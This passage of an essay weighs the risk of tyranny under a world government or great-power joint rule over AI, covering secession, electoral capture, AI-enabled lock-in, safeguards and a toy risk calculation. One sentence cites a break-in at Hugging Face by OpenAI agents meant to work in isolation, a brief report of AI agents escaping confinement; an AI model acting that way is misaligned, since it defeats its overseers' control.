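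Deudney fears what Craig calls "death by state", the killing of citizens by their own government. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. Somin adds that a world state with every nuclear weapon could destroy a rebellious city without fearing retaliation. He thinks the fear of foreign intervention somewhat restrains dictators today, but that restraint is often weak. Iraq's government killed thousands of Kurds with poison gas at Halabja in 1988, and no foreign army came to stop it.

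The political scientist Alexander Wendt told the World Government Research Network that about 190 states already have the final say over whom their armed forces may kill. A world state would not create that power, but it would let one bad ruler use it against everybody.

### Would the great powers check one another?

These objections are weaker against joint rule by the great powers, because the United States and China would keep separate armies and political systems. A Chinese dissident might still find safety in America. Somin himself prefers cooperation among a few major powers to a world state.

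But Caplan's argument depends on free rivals, and he sees much the same danger if every government is totalitarian. He discusses George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three tyrannies "prop one another up" by staying at war. Deudney argues that nuclear arsenals have already made governments more secretive, and counts this among the harms of keeping them.

Great powers have sometimes worked together against people who had fled from one of them. Germany and the Soviet Union agreed in August 1939 to divide eastern Europe, and within months Soviet police were handing German communists over to the Gestapo. Britain and the United States, both democracies, agreed at Yalta in 1945 to return Soviet citizens whom their armies had freed, and sent back roughly two million people, some by force. Partners in an AI treaty might likewise refuse asylum to anyone whom one of them accused of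 sabotage.

In a simple model, requiring several leaders to agree makes tyranny much less likely. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, imagine a coalition of democracies that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and so becomes a world government in practice. They suppose that each country's leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

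With two leaders, the same method gives 4 per cent. But China is already an autocracy, and if its leader were certain to go along, the chance would depend only on the American president and return to 20 per cent. The model also assumes that each leader's ambitions are independent of the others', although a war scare could tempt all of them at once. Adding members would make it harder for leaders to collude, but also harder for the group to agree on punishing a violation.

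### When joint rule falls apart

The partnership between Germany and the Soviet Union lasted 22 months, until Germany invaded. American and Russian cooperation after the Cold War faded much more slowly. Deudney blames governments for failing to keep up arms control measures that had worked, rather than arms control itself. That is a fair defence of the measures, but a country deciding whether to disarm has to allow for the possibility that governments will let them lapse.

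A collapse could also leave the partners in more danger than when they started. Suppose an AI treaty stops large training runs for ten years but lets companies add chips to run existing systems, and the number of chips grows by half each year. By the end, each side has about 58 times as much computing power as at the start. If the treaty then fails, both could immediately use that power for training, and governments would have less time to react than in a race that had never paused. Limiting chip production would reduce this danger, but the partners would have to give up more to keep the treaty.

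### How a world parliament could fail

A member might want to leave. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, examines four ways of dealing with this and finds that none fully works:

- **Let it go.** James Yunker would allow members to secede and to keep their own nuclear weapons. This avoids a civil war but leaves the original danger in place.
- **Put survival above sovereignty.** Amitai Etzioni's reasoning would justify force against a weak country that left. He exempts Russia and the United States from forced disarmament for practical reasons, though they have the most weapons.
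- **Threaten to rearm.** Jonathan Schell, writing about an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, would have the other members rebuild theirs. That might not deter a country about to lose a conventional war.
- **Make secession a crime.** Wendt hopes that a shared world identity would make attempts rare. Pavković replies that people who share an identity can still fight over moral questions, and that a group under attack will defend itself whatever the law says.

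A would-be tyrant might also capture a world parliament by winning an election. Somin points out that most of its voters would have little or no experience of stable democracy, and that demagogues do well when voters know little about policy. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the eight countries they think most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. They conclude that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. People who like the idea of a strong leader would not necessarily vote to abolish elections, but the gap between the two figures is large.

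Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance that it becomes one within a century is then 63 per cent. Somin gives the figure as 37 per cent, which is the chance that it stays democratic, so his example is stronger than he realised.

Deadlock can be dangerous too. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers bribed members to do so, and by 1795 they had divided up the whole country. A world parliament with two chambers could get stuck even without such an extreme rule, because a company that wanted no limits on its laboratories would need to win over only one chamber.

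### Loyal machines

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit's men refused.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could make lock-in much easier, because it would be simpler to keep AI systems permanently loyal than human supporters. AI could also search huge amounts of data for dissenters. A regime could store and copy systems that held its values, which would largely solve Caplan's problem of succession. A global government with these tools and no competitors might keep its constitution for an extremely long time.

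*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. The police cannot frighten an AI agent into obeying, and its loyalty to a party is only simulated. Automation could also leave a regime with many unemployed, angry citizens. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this view some support, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working in isolation. But if a dictator can't control an AI system, it may be that nobody can, so unreliable AI offers poor protection against tyranny.

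Governments can conduct surveillance without AI that acts on its own. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features helpful to authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and weak oversight, do not depend on the type of regime or on advanced technology. American participation would therefore not guarantee that a joint inspection system respected people's rights. 80,000 Hours warns that totalitarians could capture bodies set up to stop the misuse of dangerous technology, although it does not think this particularly likely.

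### Safeguards against a ruler who wants them gone

The simplest safeguard is a limited mandate. World Government Research Network's *New Thinking on an Old Dream* concedes that an all-powerful world state would carry an unacceptable risk of tyranny, but argues that this is no reason to reject a limited one. Somin answers that the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all grown despite their federal constitutions, and that crises weaken such limits. A body set up to stop engineered pathogens could extend its mandate to anyone who read about them. If it also interpreted its own mandate, the limit would not stop a determined ruler.

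Expiry dates have a mixed record. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend temporary arrangements like those of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. When Intelsat began in 1964, an American company held more than half the votes, but members had agreed to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973 and greatly reduced the American share. The stakes were commercial, however, and the United States wanted the other members' business. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years. By then every member of parliament came from a Nazi-approved list, and parliament renewed the Act.

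How well a right of review works depends on what the reviewers can withhold. For example, a ruler who controlled Europe's banks could have ignored the court that sided with Yassin Kadi.

Divided control is the safeguard most likely to survive, because a ruler can't abolish another country's army by decree. It could also help enforce an expiry date. Engineers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless they receive a new licence. If several countries each held part of the key needed to issue the licence, a ruler who stayed on past the deadline would start to lose computing power. But with enough time, the ruler's engineers might find a way to bypass this restriction.

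A partner strong enough to resist a tyrant is also strong enough to leave, so dividing control further makes permanent tyranny less likely but collapse more likely.

### A calculation with invented figures

Writers disagree about whether stronger global institutions would make the world safer overall. Jebari and Adler conclude that a world system of governance would significantly reduce the risk of extinction. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that giving power to a global government, as Bostrom proposes, would probably increase existential risk. A rough calculation, in which all the inputs are invented, can show which assumptions matter most.

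Suppose the world has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Its chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. If joint rule begins after 10 years and cuts the yearly chance to 0.3 per cent, the world has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first 10 years and an 89 per cent chance of avoiding it in the next 40, or about 80 per cent overall.

Joint rule might also become a permanent tyranny, which the calculation counts as just as bad as a catastrophe. If that happens in a quarter of the cases where the world avoids catastrophe, the chance of a good outcome falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the same as without joint rule.

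A 25 per cent chance of tyranny over the 40 years of joint rule is about 0.7 per cent a year. Joint rule cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points, so the risk of tyranny cancels the benefit.

The answer changes a great deal with the first input, the yearly chance of catastrophe without joint rule.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe without joint rule | Chance of surviving 50 years without it | Chance of surviving with joint rule from year 10 | Chance of tyranny that cancels the gain |
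|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 77.8% | 84.3% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 80.2% | 24.6% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 72.5% | 49.7% |

Someone who puts the yearly danger at 2 per cent should accept joint rule even if its chance of ending in tyranny is almost 50 per cent, while someone who puts the danger at half a per cent should refuse if the chance of tyranny is above 8 per cent. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous joint rule is and still disagree about whether to try it.

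Caplan's guess of 25 per cent for a world with one country is similar to the break-even figure in the middle row, but it covers a thousand years. Spread evenly, the risk would be only about 1 per cent over 40 years. His guess therefore weakens the case for joint rule less than the similarity suggests, unless most of the danger comes early.

The break-even chance also depends on how bad the tyranny is. 80,000 Hours quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who distinguishes between a "dark age", from which humanity can recover, and a true existential catastrophe. If tyranny counts as half as bad as catastrophe, the break-even chance in the middle row doubles to about 49 per cent.

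Waiting also lowers the chance of survival. With a yearly danger of 1 per cent, that chance is 86 per cent if joint rule begins at once, 80 per cent if it begins after 10 years and 75 per cent if it begins after 20. But a delay might be worthwhile if governments used it to negotiate better safeguards. If joint rule beginning in year 10 carries a 20 per cent chance of tyranny, waiting until year 20 is worthwhile only if the extra decade brings that chance below about 14 per cent.

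The model leaves out several things:

- **Joint rule may never form.** If its chance of forming is only 50 per cent, the overall chance of survival is about 70 per cent instead of 80, even before counting tyranny.
- **It may collapse.** The yearly danger could then rise above its original 1 per cent.
- **Creating it may start a war.** MacAskill and Hadshar warn that countries left out of an AGI project might steal its models or attack it.
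- **Tyranny can arise without it.** AI could help national governments entrench themselves too, so only the extra risk from joint rule should count against it.
- **It might improve.** Joint rule could become more democratic, as Tännsjö hopes.
- **The world does not end in year 50.** A lower risk of catastrophe keeps saving lives after that, and a permanent tyranny keeps doing harm.

The model also treats every catastrophe as final, although a smaller one might frighten governments into reform. Deudney used to expect the use of a nuclear weapon to have this effect. By 2016 he was less confident, and feared it might instead lead to a long period of further arms racing and nuclear attacks.
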